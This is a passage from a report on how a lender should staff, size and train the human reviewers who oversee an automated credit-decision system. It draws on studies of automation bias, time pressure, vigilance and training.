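An experiment closer to the lender's business partly supports the same conclusion. In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, Dikmen and Burns (2022) asked non-experts to invest in a simulated market for loans between individuals, with an AI assistant. Participants with access to knowledge drawn from expert decision makers relied less on the assistant when it was wrong, but their overall investment results were no better. One possible reason is that they also rejected some good advice. The lender would see such rejections in its false-override rate.

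By contrast, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that army cadets' trust in an algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets had training in both high-stakes decisions and AI, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference at all.

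A little knowledge of AI may even do harm. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, in which people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject algorithmic advice. Automation bias appeared among those with somewhat more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. If training moves people along the same curve, a short general course on AI could make a sceptical loan officer too trusting. The survey compared different people, though, and did not follow anyone through a course.

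Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) found hardly any effect of either kind of knowledge in *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*. They had 85 people use a chatbot to find ways of saving energy at home, then compared groups with more and less knowledge of energy and of AI on 20 measures. Only one measure differed significantly, and AI literacy accounted for the difference. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result.

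Jung and colleagues also sorted participants by how much they thought they knew. This is a weak basis, because Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found in *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) that self-reported and objective measures of AI literacy do not match. Confidence is no better guide. In 79% of the cases where Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The lender shouldn't use people's ratings of their own skill to fill in their profiles.

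On balance, the case reviewer needs to know lending thoroughly. She also needs to know which borrowers' data this system was trained on, where it tends to fail, and what its scores mean, but she doesn't need to understand the mathematics.

She also can't be expected to discover from individual cases that the system's confidence scores are too high. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports experiments in which only about 26% of participants who worked with an overconfident AI noticed the problem, as did about 29% of those who worked with an underconfident one. Most thought the confidence levels were appropriate. The analyst has to detect the problem with her calibration chart and then tell the reviewers.

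The reviewer's profile should include the ability to form a view of the file before looking at the recommendation. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) gave 218 people the CVs of six job applicants with an algorithm's rating of each. Three of the ratings were 40% too low. Participants departed further from the wrong ratings than from the right ones, partly because the wrong ones clashed with their expectations. Explanations of the ratings made this clash less obvious, and participants who received them stayed closer to the wrong ratings. A reviewer who reads "refused because of unstable income" before opening the payslips has no expectation of her own to compare with the explanation.

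### Supervising instead of redoing the work

Expertise in the subject brings its own difficulty. In co-design workshops that Faas and colleagues ran in 2025, experts supervising an AI marking system tended to mark everything again. There were four workshops, each with three people who had experience of marking. In one two-hour session, participants supervised the system and discussed what they had needed, and in another they designed a better screen on paper.

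Participants wanted to understand their role, understand the AI, contribute something meaningful, and exchange views with other overseers and even with the AI. The first two needs were connected. One participant said the layout looked like an ordinary exam, so "I reverted to old habits of grading exams". Another member of that group thought it would have been easier to switch to supervising if they had known more about the system. This is a better argument for teaching case reviewers about the model than any in the previous experiments, because it concerns how they approach the work as well as how many errors they find.

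Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers, and one separated finding errors from correcting them. The lender can copy these designs only in part, because a person must decide on each of the 2,000 referred applicants and so needs the accept button. The reviewer's skill in this work lies in judging how closely to examine each file. The workshop designs are better suited to sample checks of the 18,000 automatic decisions, which aim to find weaknesses and report them.

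Participants also wanted to sort answers by the AI's confidence and start with the lowest. This is reasonable if the analyst has checked that the confidence scores are sound, but otherwise it may waste effort.

One participant concentrated on answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt guilty about taking points away from students. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed and found the work more satisfying. Case reviewers may react the same way. Catching the misread salary means refusing a loan that the system had recommended, and a reviewer who enjoys helping applicants may check refusals much more carefully than approvals. Her profile should require her to override both wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

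The workshops provide ideas more than proof. Faas and colleagues studied the participants' experiences and designs but did not test whether the new screens helped anyone catch more errors. The 12 participants were also all aged 20 to 32 and from universities, and none had much experience with AI marking.

### Skill in moral judgment

The lender defines a wrong recommendation as one that departs from its credit policy. A reviewer could therefore catch every wrong recommendation while applying a policy that treats seasonal workers unfairly. Someone has to notice the unfairness, and that takes a skill other than lending or statistics.

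Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, argue that discussions of oversight focus on procedures, although the purpose of oversight is to bring in human discretion. They propose "moral exercises", structured sessions in which people reflect on a concrete AI system. The format is inspired by how early monastic communities made decisions together. Participants write down the risks they see and choose the one that matters most to them, then do the same with recommendations. They sit in a circle and read their choices aloud without comment while the others take notes. Everyone picks one recommendation made by somebody else. In the full version, small groups then agree on shortlists, which the moderators combine into a ranking.

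They tried this three times in 2024. At a digital services company in Milan, 13 employees spent four hours on a virtual assistant that the company was testing. The employees strongly agreed that a multidisciplinary committee should monitor the assistant's quality, and the company used the results in developing it. On a five-point scale, the employees rated their comfort at 4.8 and the stimulus to ethical reflection at 4.2. All of them fully agreed that practising moral abilities was useful in their profession.

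The other two pilots lasted 90 minutes and left out the final group stage. At a research workshop, 20 participants discussed a fictional AI tutor and often resorted to stock phrases such as "human in the loop". Crafa and Scantamburlo suspect that the subject was too remote from the participants' lives. In the last pilot, 15 students considered a university chatbot. One said they would have put sustainability first if working alone, but the group settled on shared concerns such as data privacy. That could mean that the student learned from the others or that a minority view was lost.

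Participants liked the exercises, which also produced something useful at the company. Whether the exercises improve moral judgment is unknown. Crafa and Scantamburlo moderated the sessions themselves and did not test whether anyone supervised a system better afterwards. They acknowledge that the effect on participants is hard to measure.

This is too little for the lender to make the exercises a condition of competence. The lender can still describe moral judgment in the profiles in observable terms. A case reviewer should be able to point to a file where the policy gives a clear answer that seems unfair, and explain why it seems unfair. The compliance officer and the accountable manager should be able to give reasons a refused applicant could understand for keeping or changing the policy.

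A session on seasonal workers would be an easy way to practise, since the staff already know the problem. The lender should think about who takes part. At the Milan company, some participants felt that reading in turn gave everyone an equal voice, while others were uneasy about having people of different rank in the room. A reviewer who thinks the refusal policy is unfair may not want to read that opinion aloud in front of the manager who wrote the policy.

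## Working out how many supervisors are needed

Once the lender knows what skills its case reviewers need, it can calculate how many of them to employ:

Headcount = (cases × minutes per case ÷ 60) ÷ (productive hours per person × share of time left after training and cover)

The reviewers handle the referrals and check a random sample of the automatic decisions. All the inputs below are assumptions, and a real organisation should replace them with its own figures.

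| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Referred applications | 2,000 × 12 ÷ 60 | 400 hours a month |
| Randomly checked automatic decisions | 300 × 20 ÷ 60 | 100 hours a month |
| Time one person can give | 110 × 0.85 | 93.5 hours a month |
| Headcount | 500 ÷ 93.5 | 5.35, so six people |

The 110 hours are a full-time month minus holidays, sickness, meetings and breaks. The 85% allows for training and for covering other desks. If a check of 300 decisions found no errors, the lender could be fairly confident that fewer than about 1% of its automatic decisions are wrong. The six people are all case reviewers, so the performance analyst, the compliance officer and the accountable manager are additional.

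The number of supervisors depends most on the minutes each referral takes. At 10 minutes the lender needs five people, and at 15 it needs seven. It should time experienced reviewers on real files, including some with known errors, because a team that just clicks "accept" will log times that are far too low. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who detected a hidden defect tended to spend longer on the task, although some of that extra time may have been spent following up the defect.

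Six people supply 561 hours for 500 hours of work, which leaves little slack. If 180 applicants a month ask for a human to reconsider an automatic decision and each review takes 20 minutes, the work rises to 560 hours, and any busy week would start a backlog.

### When the volume doubles

Suppose applications double to 40,000 a month, the lender keeps checking the same share of automatic decisions, and nobody joins the team. At the old pace, the work would take 1,000 hours and require 11 people, but the six reviewers still have only 561 hours. The random checks, now 600, take 200 of those hours, which leaves 361 hours for 4,000 referrals, or 5.4 minutes each instead of 12. Holding the random checks at 300 would raise this to 6.9 minutes, and dropping them would raise it to 8.4.

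If the reviewers insist on 12 minutes, the queue grows instead, by about 2,200 referrals a month. To avoid this, according to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), the arrival rate of cases divided by the reviewers' combined completion rate must stay below 1. At the lender, this ratio is 0.89 before the doubling and 1.78 after it.

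The paper proposes adjusting the system to refer fewer cases when reviewers are at capacity. The system refers a case when it can't narrow the answer down to one, which happens less often if the organisation tolerates a higher error rate. This keeps the queue under control, but the size of the team then determines how many mistakes the lender accepts. A lender that does this should at least record the new error rate and have the accountable manager approve it.

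Management can see a backlog but not hurried reviews. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which is mainly about AI-generated text, argues that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity. If that happened at the lender, its reports would still show that a human had decided every referral.

### What less time does to the checking

The best evidence on halving the time per case comes from the US Patent Office. Examiners there get fewer hours per application each time they move up a pay grade. In artificial intelligence, for example, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade studied to 23.4 at the highest. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions, using 1.4 million applications. As review time fell by roughly half, the share of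 applications they granted rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take the most work. Owners renewed the resulting patents less often and other patents cited them less, which suggests that some should not have been granted.

The comparison with the lender is close in one respect, since an examiner who finds no reason to reject an application must grant it, much as a reviewer who finds nothing wrong will accept the recommendation. But patent examiners spend hours on each application, where the lender's reviewers spend minutes, and some of the promotions that cut examiners' time also end a senior colleague's checks on their work. Frakes and Wasserman could partly separate the two effects because other promotions cut the time without changing the checks.

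Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to find a gun or knife in an X-ray image. Participants had to uncover the image piece by piece with a mouse, so the experimenters could see how much of it they searched. Those with five seconds detected threats less well and uncovered less of the bags that contained no threat. Half the trials included advice from an automated aid that was right 85% of the time, but the advice made performance worse overall.

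Experts also rely on advice when they are short of time. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases participants gave up a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one. Under time pressure, they did not do this more often, but they relied more on the AI and made larger errors. A pathologist can move an estimate part of the way towards the AI's, whereas a loan reviewer must either accept a recommendation or overrule it, so it is hard to predict whether relying more on the AI under time pressure would make her miss more errors.

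The lender can't use any of these experiments to calculate how many more errors reviewers would miss if they had less time per referral. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling a radiologist's reading rate raises the risk of omission errors by 25%. With 4,000 referrals a month, there would be 200 wrong recommendations, and reviewers with a hit rate of 60% would miss 80 of them. If doubling their pace raised that number by 25%, they would miss 100. This is a guess based on radiology, so the lender should measure its own hit rate before and after any change in workload.

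### Long stretches of monitoring

Researchers have known since the 1940s that people watching for rare signals get worse at it over time. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes. Some employers limit continuous work for this reason. Airport baggage screeners, for instance, often stop every 20 to 30 minutes.

It is much less certain whether the decline also affects experts doing their normal jobs. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women, read by 360 experts. The experts detected cancer as reliably after 200 women's mammograms as at the start of a session. They also worked faster and recalled fewer women for further tests (3.24% instead of 4.66%). Only four earlier studies had looked for the decline in real work. In one of them,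 baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour found as many simulated threats as colleagues who stopped after 20 minutes.

Bowel scans give the opposite result. Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, examined 5,191 scans that seven radiologists had read at two hospitals. Later tests confirmed polyps or cancer in 12.3% of patients whose scans a radiologist read first that day, but in 7.6% of those whose scans were read fifth or later. The paper recommends at least 20 minutes per scan and no more than four scans without a break. Radiologists may have read some urgent cases first, which would exaggerate the decline, although both hospitals normally worked in date order.

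The type of work may explain the difference. The breast experts typically spent 36 seconds on each woman's images and chose their own pace and breaks, whereas a normal bowel scan took about half an hour. Loan files take 12 minutes each, which is between the two. The lender has good reason to let reviewers choose their breaks, and it can compare hit rates early and late in the day to see whether tiredness is a problem.

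Long gaps between errors may matter more than the length of a session. With 100 wrong recommendations a month shared among six people, each reviewer meets fewer than one per working day. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure by the AI, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but the lender shouldn't expect one bad recommendation to keep a reviewer alert until the next.

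Gaube and colleagues describe people as poorly suited to prolonged passive monitoring. Having someone watch 18,000 automatic decisions on a screen would therefore be a poor use of a salary. Random checks at least give that person specific files to examine and questions to answer.

### Every case, referred cases or a sample

The lender could ask its reviewers to look at more or fewer of the 20,000 applications. With 12 minutes for each full review and 20 for each random check, the choices compare as follows:

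| What people review | Hours a month | People | What escapes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every application | 4,000 | 43 | Errors that reviewers overlook, in files that are nearly all correct |
| Referred applications only | 400 | 5 | Every error among the 18,000 automatic decisions |
| Referred applications and 300 random checks | 500 | 6 | Nearly all individual errors among the 18,000, though the lender learns how common they are |
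| 300 random checks only | 100 | 2 | The same, plus nearly all of the 100 wrong recommendations, which now take effect |

If 1% of the automatic decisions are wrong, that is 180 a month, and a random check of 300 will find about three. The check therefore does very little for individual applicants, but it lets the analyst judge whether the automatic decisions are good enough to go unreviewed, which is worth the sixth salary. The last row is cheap because the system would decide every application alone, but the lender would then need a valid GDPR exception for all 20,000.

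Some organisations review far less than the lender, whose random check covers one automatic decision in 60. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how the AI developer Anthropic supervises its own AI agents. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them.

Reviewing decisions only when someone complains is cheaper still. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, people can appeal when an online platform removes their post or suspends their account. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. People who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so 30% is not the platforms' overall error rate. But this approach misses errors that nobody complains about. At the lender, an applicant who wrongly received a loan she can't afford has no reason to complain until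 she misses a payment.

The share of cases that people need to review also depends on the system, and its accuracy is a poor guide. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. One needed human review of 39.2% of its cases to reach the same reliability that the other reached with 29.6%. At 20,000 applications a month, the first system would require 1,920 more reviews, or four more people. A lender choosing between two vendors should ask how well each system identifies the cases it gets wrong.

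### Published staffing figures

Few organisations publish numbers that the lender could compare with its six supervisors. The largest online platforms are an exception. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) explains that the Digital Services Act requires them to report on content moderation twice a year, now in a common format. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024. By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, according to Social Media Today (2026), and it removed about 104 million uploads in those six months, 94.1% of them without human review.

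That leaves about six million removals for people, or some 1,600 per moderator. But moderators also review posts they leave up, so nobody can calculate the minutes per case from these figures. A total can also hide gaps in skills. Euronews (2024) reported that the 6,354 included six people for Estonian and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. Similarly, the lender could have six reviewers, none of whom can read a Polish tax return.

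Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress. Nobody outside the companies can tell which ratio is closer to what is needed, because all seven American companies questioned by a US senator refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

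The number of supervisors on duty is also different from the number employed. Keeping one seat filled day and night takes about 730 hours a month. At the lender's 93.5 available hours per person, each seat needs nearly eight employees, and Waymo's 70 seats need about 550. An organisation whose system runs around the clock has to plan for this even if it has few cases.

### Own staff, a shared pool or a contractor

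For six supervisors, the lender would normally use its own staff. They know its credit policy, can open all the documents and work close to the analyst who needs to hear about patterns. But the lender also pays them in quiet months, and it can't recruit and train a seventh in time for a sudden peak.

A shared pool of reviewers could serve two desks, such as personal loans and car finance. If each desk needs 5.35 people, then after rounding up they need 12 separately but only 11 together. Reviewers may also be able to cover a busy week at one desk when the other is quiet. Pooling works only if every reviewer knows where both systems tend to fail.

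Hiring contractors is usually the fastest way to add reviewers. The lender must still ensure that they meet the conditions in Article 26 of the AI Act, and it needs its own staff to check this. Gaube and colleagues warn against productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A fee per case is such a target, so paying by the hour is safer. If the system's vendor offers to supply the reviewers, the lender should probably decline, because they would be looking for faults in their own employer's product.

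Waymo's experience suggests checking whether remote supervisors know the rules and conditions of the place they supervise. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office that is strongly critical of the industry, says half of the company's remote assistants work overseas and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The report doesn't establish where that assistant was or whether the lack of an American licence played a part. A lender should similarly test contractors on the payslips, benefits and credit law of the country where it lends before they see a live file.

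The lender could also keep the referrals in house and give the random checks to a contractor. The checks don't require a same-day answer or the power to override decisions, and an outsider has less reason to defend the system.

### When to automate less

A growing lender needs to set a written limit on reviewers' workload before they reach it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer, and slowing the system down, pausing part of it or adding reviewers when the load exceeds that maximum. After doing the random checks, six reviewers at the lender have time for about 2,300 referrals a month at 12 minutes each. If there are more referrals than that, the lender should make applicants wait longer or hire more reviewers.

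Sometimes the system doesn't save any work. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models a workflow as a queue, shows that AI relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing its output and repairing the errors that escape review together take less human time than doing the task by hand. Suppose each of the 78 wrong decisions that still get past the lender's reviewers every month takes two hours to correct. That adds 156 hours, or nearly five minutes per referral, and brings the total staff time per referral to almost 17 minutes. If a loan officer could decide the same file from scratch in 15 minutes, the lender would do better without the recommendations.

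Adding reviewers won't help with errors that no reviewer can see. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. The lender then has to move the affected applications, such as those of seasonal workers, from the system to loan officers, which requires more staff. Suppose the system decides 400 of these applications automatically each month, and a loan officer needs 30 minutes to obtain the missing documents and decide each one. That adds 200 hours of work a month, and the team grows from six to eight. A lender that can't pay for the two extra people should delay those decisions or postpone the launch, because it already knows the system gets them wrong.

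## Training supervisors to catch errors

A larger team gives the lender more hours for checking, but wrong recommendations still get through if its reviewers don't recognise them. Training can help, but the evidence is limited, and the most useful experiments tested engineering students in a spacecraft simulator rather than loan officers reviewing referrals.

### How wrong advice affects experts

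In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system, which they presented as a new product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even for very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

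The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that experts are susceptible to wrong advice, but the lender can't infer its own hit rate from these percentages.

A system can also mislead people by raising no alarm. Sánchez describes a small study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers call missing a problem because the system did not flag it an omission error, and following wrong advice a commission error. The lender's reviewer makes a commission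 error when she accepts a refusal based on a misread salary, and an omission error when she overlooks a second loan on a bank statement because the system did not flag it.

People defer to human experts as well as to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez reports, physicians received the same wrong advice from either an "AI system" or a "human expert", and it harmed their accuracy about as much in both cases. A course that only teaches people to distrust AI therefore misses part of the problem.

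### Which errors people overlook

A much larger experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), shows which kinds of error people miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites it as an example of automation bias. In the experiment, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, and the results cover the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

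Participants corrected 82% of simple slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or category. But they corrected only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. At the lender, a misplaced digit in an applicant's salary resembles the simple slips, while a one-off bonus that the system counts as regular income, against the credit policy, is more like the errors that most participants missed. Reviewers particularly need to practise catching errors that break the policy in this way.

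Participants were also less likely to reject a figure when doing so took more effort. Half had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer wrong figures than those who only had to click "incorrect". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights this finding, but the first group was no less accurate overall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, though a larger one might have worked.

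Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, so Beck and colleagues suggest measuring reviewers' attitudes. The lender should be careful about applying this result, because more than half of the scored suggestions in the experiment were wrong, compared with only 5% of its own recommendations. If a course in scepticism raised the share of errors its reviewers catch from 60% to 80%, they would catch 20 more errors a month. But the total number of wrong decisions would fall only if the share of correct recommendations they override rose by less than about one percentage point.

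### Doctors who had taken an AI course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports the best-known trial with AI-trained professionals. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

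NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that physicians given sound ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians were free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% in both groups consulted it.

The 20 hours of training did not fully protect these doctors, though it may have helped them. Sánchez points out that the trial cannot show what the course did, because all 44 doctors had taken it. Physicians without the training might have lost 25 points, or the same 14.

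A related trial has the same limitation. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), physicians who could use a language model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The abstract presents this as a case for AI education, but both groups had received AI training, so the difference measures the effect of access to the model. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so even trained users evidently failed to benefit from some of its good advice.

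In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested giving physicians help while they were making a decision. They randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to see ChatGPT's recommendations either alone or with two additions. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, and the other was a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other language models. Three of the six recommendations were wrong. Physicians who saw the additions scored 7.6 points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial can't separate the effects of the two additions, but it suggests that trained people still benefit from being told where to look. A lender can do this partly in training and partly on the screen.

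### Warnings and first-hand failures

The cheapest intervention is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a setting close to the lender's, the preselection of job applicants with an AI dashboard. Some participants received general information about the system, some also learned about its possible errors, and others read that they were responsible for the decision. Those who knew about the errors checked the applicants' data more thoroughly, but reminding people of their responsibility had no such effect. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, though this was a correlation and doesn't prove that the warning led to better choices.

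Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), compared warning people that a computer aid might fail with both warning them and letting them experience failures. They had 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The aid sounded an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault, and the students could check the readings themselves. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, it also failed during practice, when two of ten faults set off no alarm. After each 20-minute unit, an experimenter told these students how well they had detected the faults. The other students practised with an aid that worked perfectly.

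In the test that followed, the aid reported nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures during practice. The next time the aid missed a fault, the two groups were almost level, at 22% and 18%, presumably because the warned students had now experienced a failure too.

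At the end the aid made a wrong diagnosis, an error none of the students had met during practice, and 74% of them followed it. Practice with missed alarms had made no difference. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, students who practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every function of a system and the ways each can fail. Practising only on misread salaries may not make a reviewer better at noticing a missing warning.

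Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), used the same kind of simulator with 88 students. All had passed a test of diagnosing faults without the aid and had been told to check its diagnoses. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave all the students a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 followed it (4.5%), compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4%). The number of correct diagnoses beforehand, either five or 20, made no significant difference. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure slowly regained their trust in the aid but kept checking nearly all the relevant readings.

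Those sessions lasted only two hours, so they do not show whether the effect would last through two quiet weeks at a referral desk. Both experiments also used small groups, and neither measured how often students rejected a correct diagnosis. That omission matters to the lender because 95% of its recommendations are correct.

Seeing errors may not be enough if people don't recognise them. In the emissions experiment, the first three figures shown to half the participants were wrong, and this had no clear effect on how they handled the rest. Beck and colleagues describe no feedback on those three answers, whereas in Reichenbach's simulator a wrong repair left the alarm light red. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is a good reason for the lender to tell trainees straight away which recommendations were wrong.

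Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) are more pessimistic. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, they found automation bias in both novices and experts and wrote that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey also co-wrote both simulator studies. The review's claim is compatible with the results of those studies if "prevented" means eliminated, because the right practice reduced the number of errors but a few well-prepared students still followed the wrong advice.

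### Looking without noticing

Reichenbach and colleagues also examined why 11 students followed the aid's final wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened every reading they needed. Four had opened every one but could not correctly recall what they had seen. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

A trainer at the lender can make the same distinction. When a trainee accepts a wrong recommendation, the log may show whether she opened the payslip. If she did, the trainer can hide it and ask her what salary it showed. A trainee who never opened it needs a better checking routine. One who opened it but can't remember the figure could write the salary down before accepting. One who noticed the mismatch and still accepted may doubt her judgment or not know she is allowed to override the recommendation. No experiment cited here has tested these remedies, but they fit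 the causes better than another lecture on automation bias would.

### Forming a view first

Trainees should also practise forming a view before they see the system's recommendation, which is already part of the case reviewer's profile. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) draws a similar conclusion from several of the studies it reviewed. This approach works less well for people who know little about the subject.

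Writing down an answer first did not stop participants in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) from deferring to a language model, because most of them knew little about the subjects, though testing this was not the study's main purpose. The 192 participants each received four difficult questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They recorded their answer and how sure they were of it, then discussed the question with the model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Before the discussion, participants were right 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, still less often than the model alone (75%).

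Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the discussion. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often than the other participants when the model was wrong. The last result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. Some received structured guidance for this research, but it gave them no overall advantage.

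The lender's reviewers know far more about lending than these participants knew about contract law, so forming their own view first should protect them better. Trainees can also practise arguing the other side. Before accepting a recommendation to approve or refuse a loan, a trainee would search the applicant's documents for the strongest evidence against it. She should look there rather than in the system's own explanation, which is likely to support the recommendation.

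### Experts doing their own work

Most of these participants were students, online workers or doctors given invented patients. Automation bias may be weaker in experts doing their real jobs. Among the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche surveyed, nine found automation bias and four did not. All four that did not find it tested experts in the field on tasks that matched their work. At least five of the nine used online workers on questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The few studies that found bias among experts doing realistic tasks had much weaker evidence of it.

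Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no reason to make an effort. That is plausible, so the lender shouldn't assume that its reviewers will perform as badly as online workers. But counting studies gives little information about the size of the effect, and a small study can easily miss it. Also, the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were experts rating the kind of image they rate at work. The survey found more bias in tasks that involve a prediction, so reviewers may defer to the system more when judging whether a borrower with an unusual history will repay than when comparing a salary with a payslip.

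Training in the subject itself may help supervisors avoid being misled by an algorithm's errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and in 45.3% when it was wrong. Residents in their last two years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, stayed close to 90% either way.

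The senior residents had done the rotation but also had more general experience, so Atman and colleagues can't tell which of these protected them. The residents seem to have done much better than Dratsch's very experienced readers, perhaps because the reports already described the findings in words, so nobody had to interpret an image. A loan file is more like the written reports. If it contains a payslip that the reviewer can read, she has firm evidence to check the system's recommendation against.

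### Three parts of a curriculum

The lender's training should start with lending skill, which reviewers need before they can judge any recommendation. The rest of the training has three parts, which should get very different amounts of time.

Two hours of general AI literacy training should be enough, and nothing suggests that a longer general course would help reviewers catch more errors. Reviewers should learn that the system derives its rules from past cases, that a score is an estimate, and that people can trust such a system too much or too little. There is also some reason to teach them about automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues describe an older flight-simulator study in which participants who learned about the bias, and were encouraged to check the system, did better than those who were only prompted to check. The training also contributes to the AI literacy measures that EU law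 requires.

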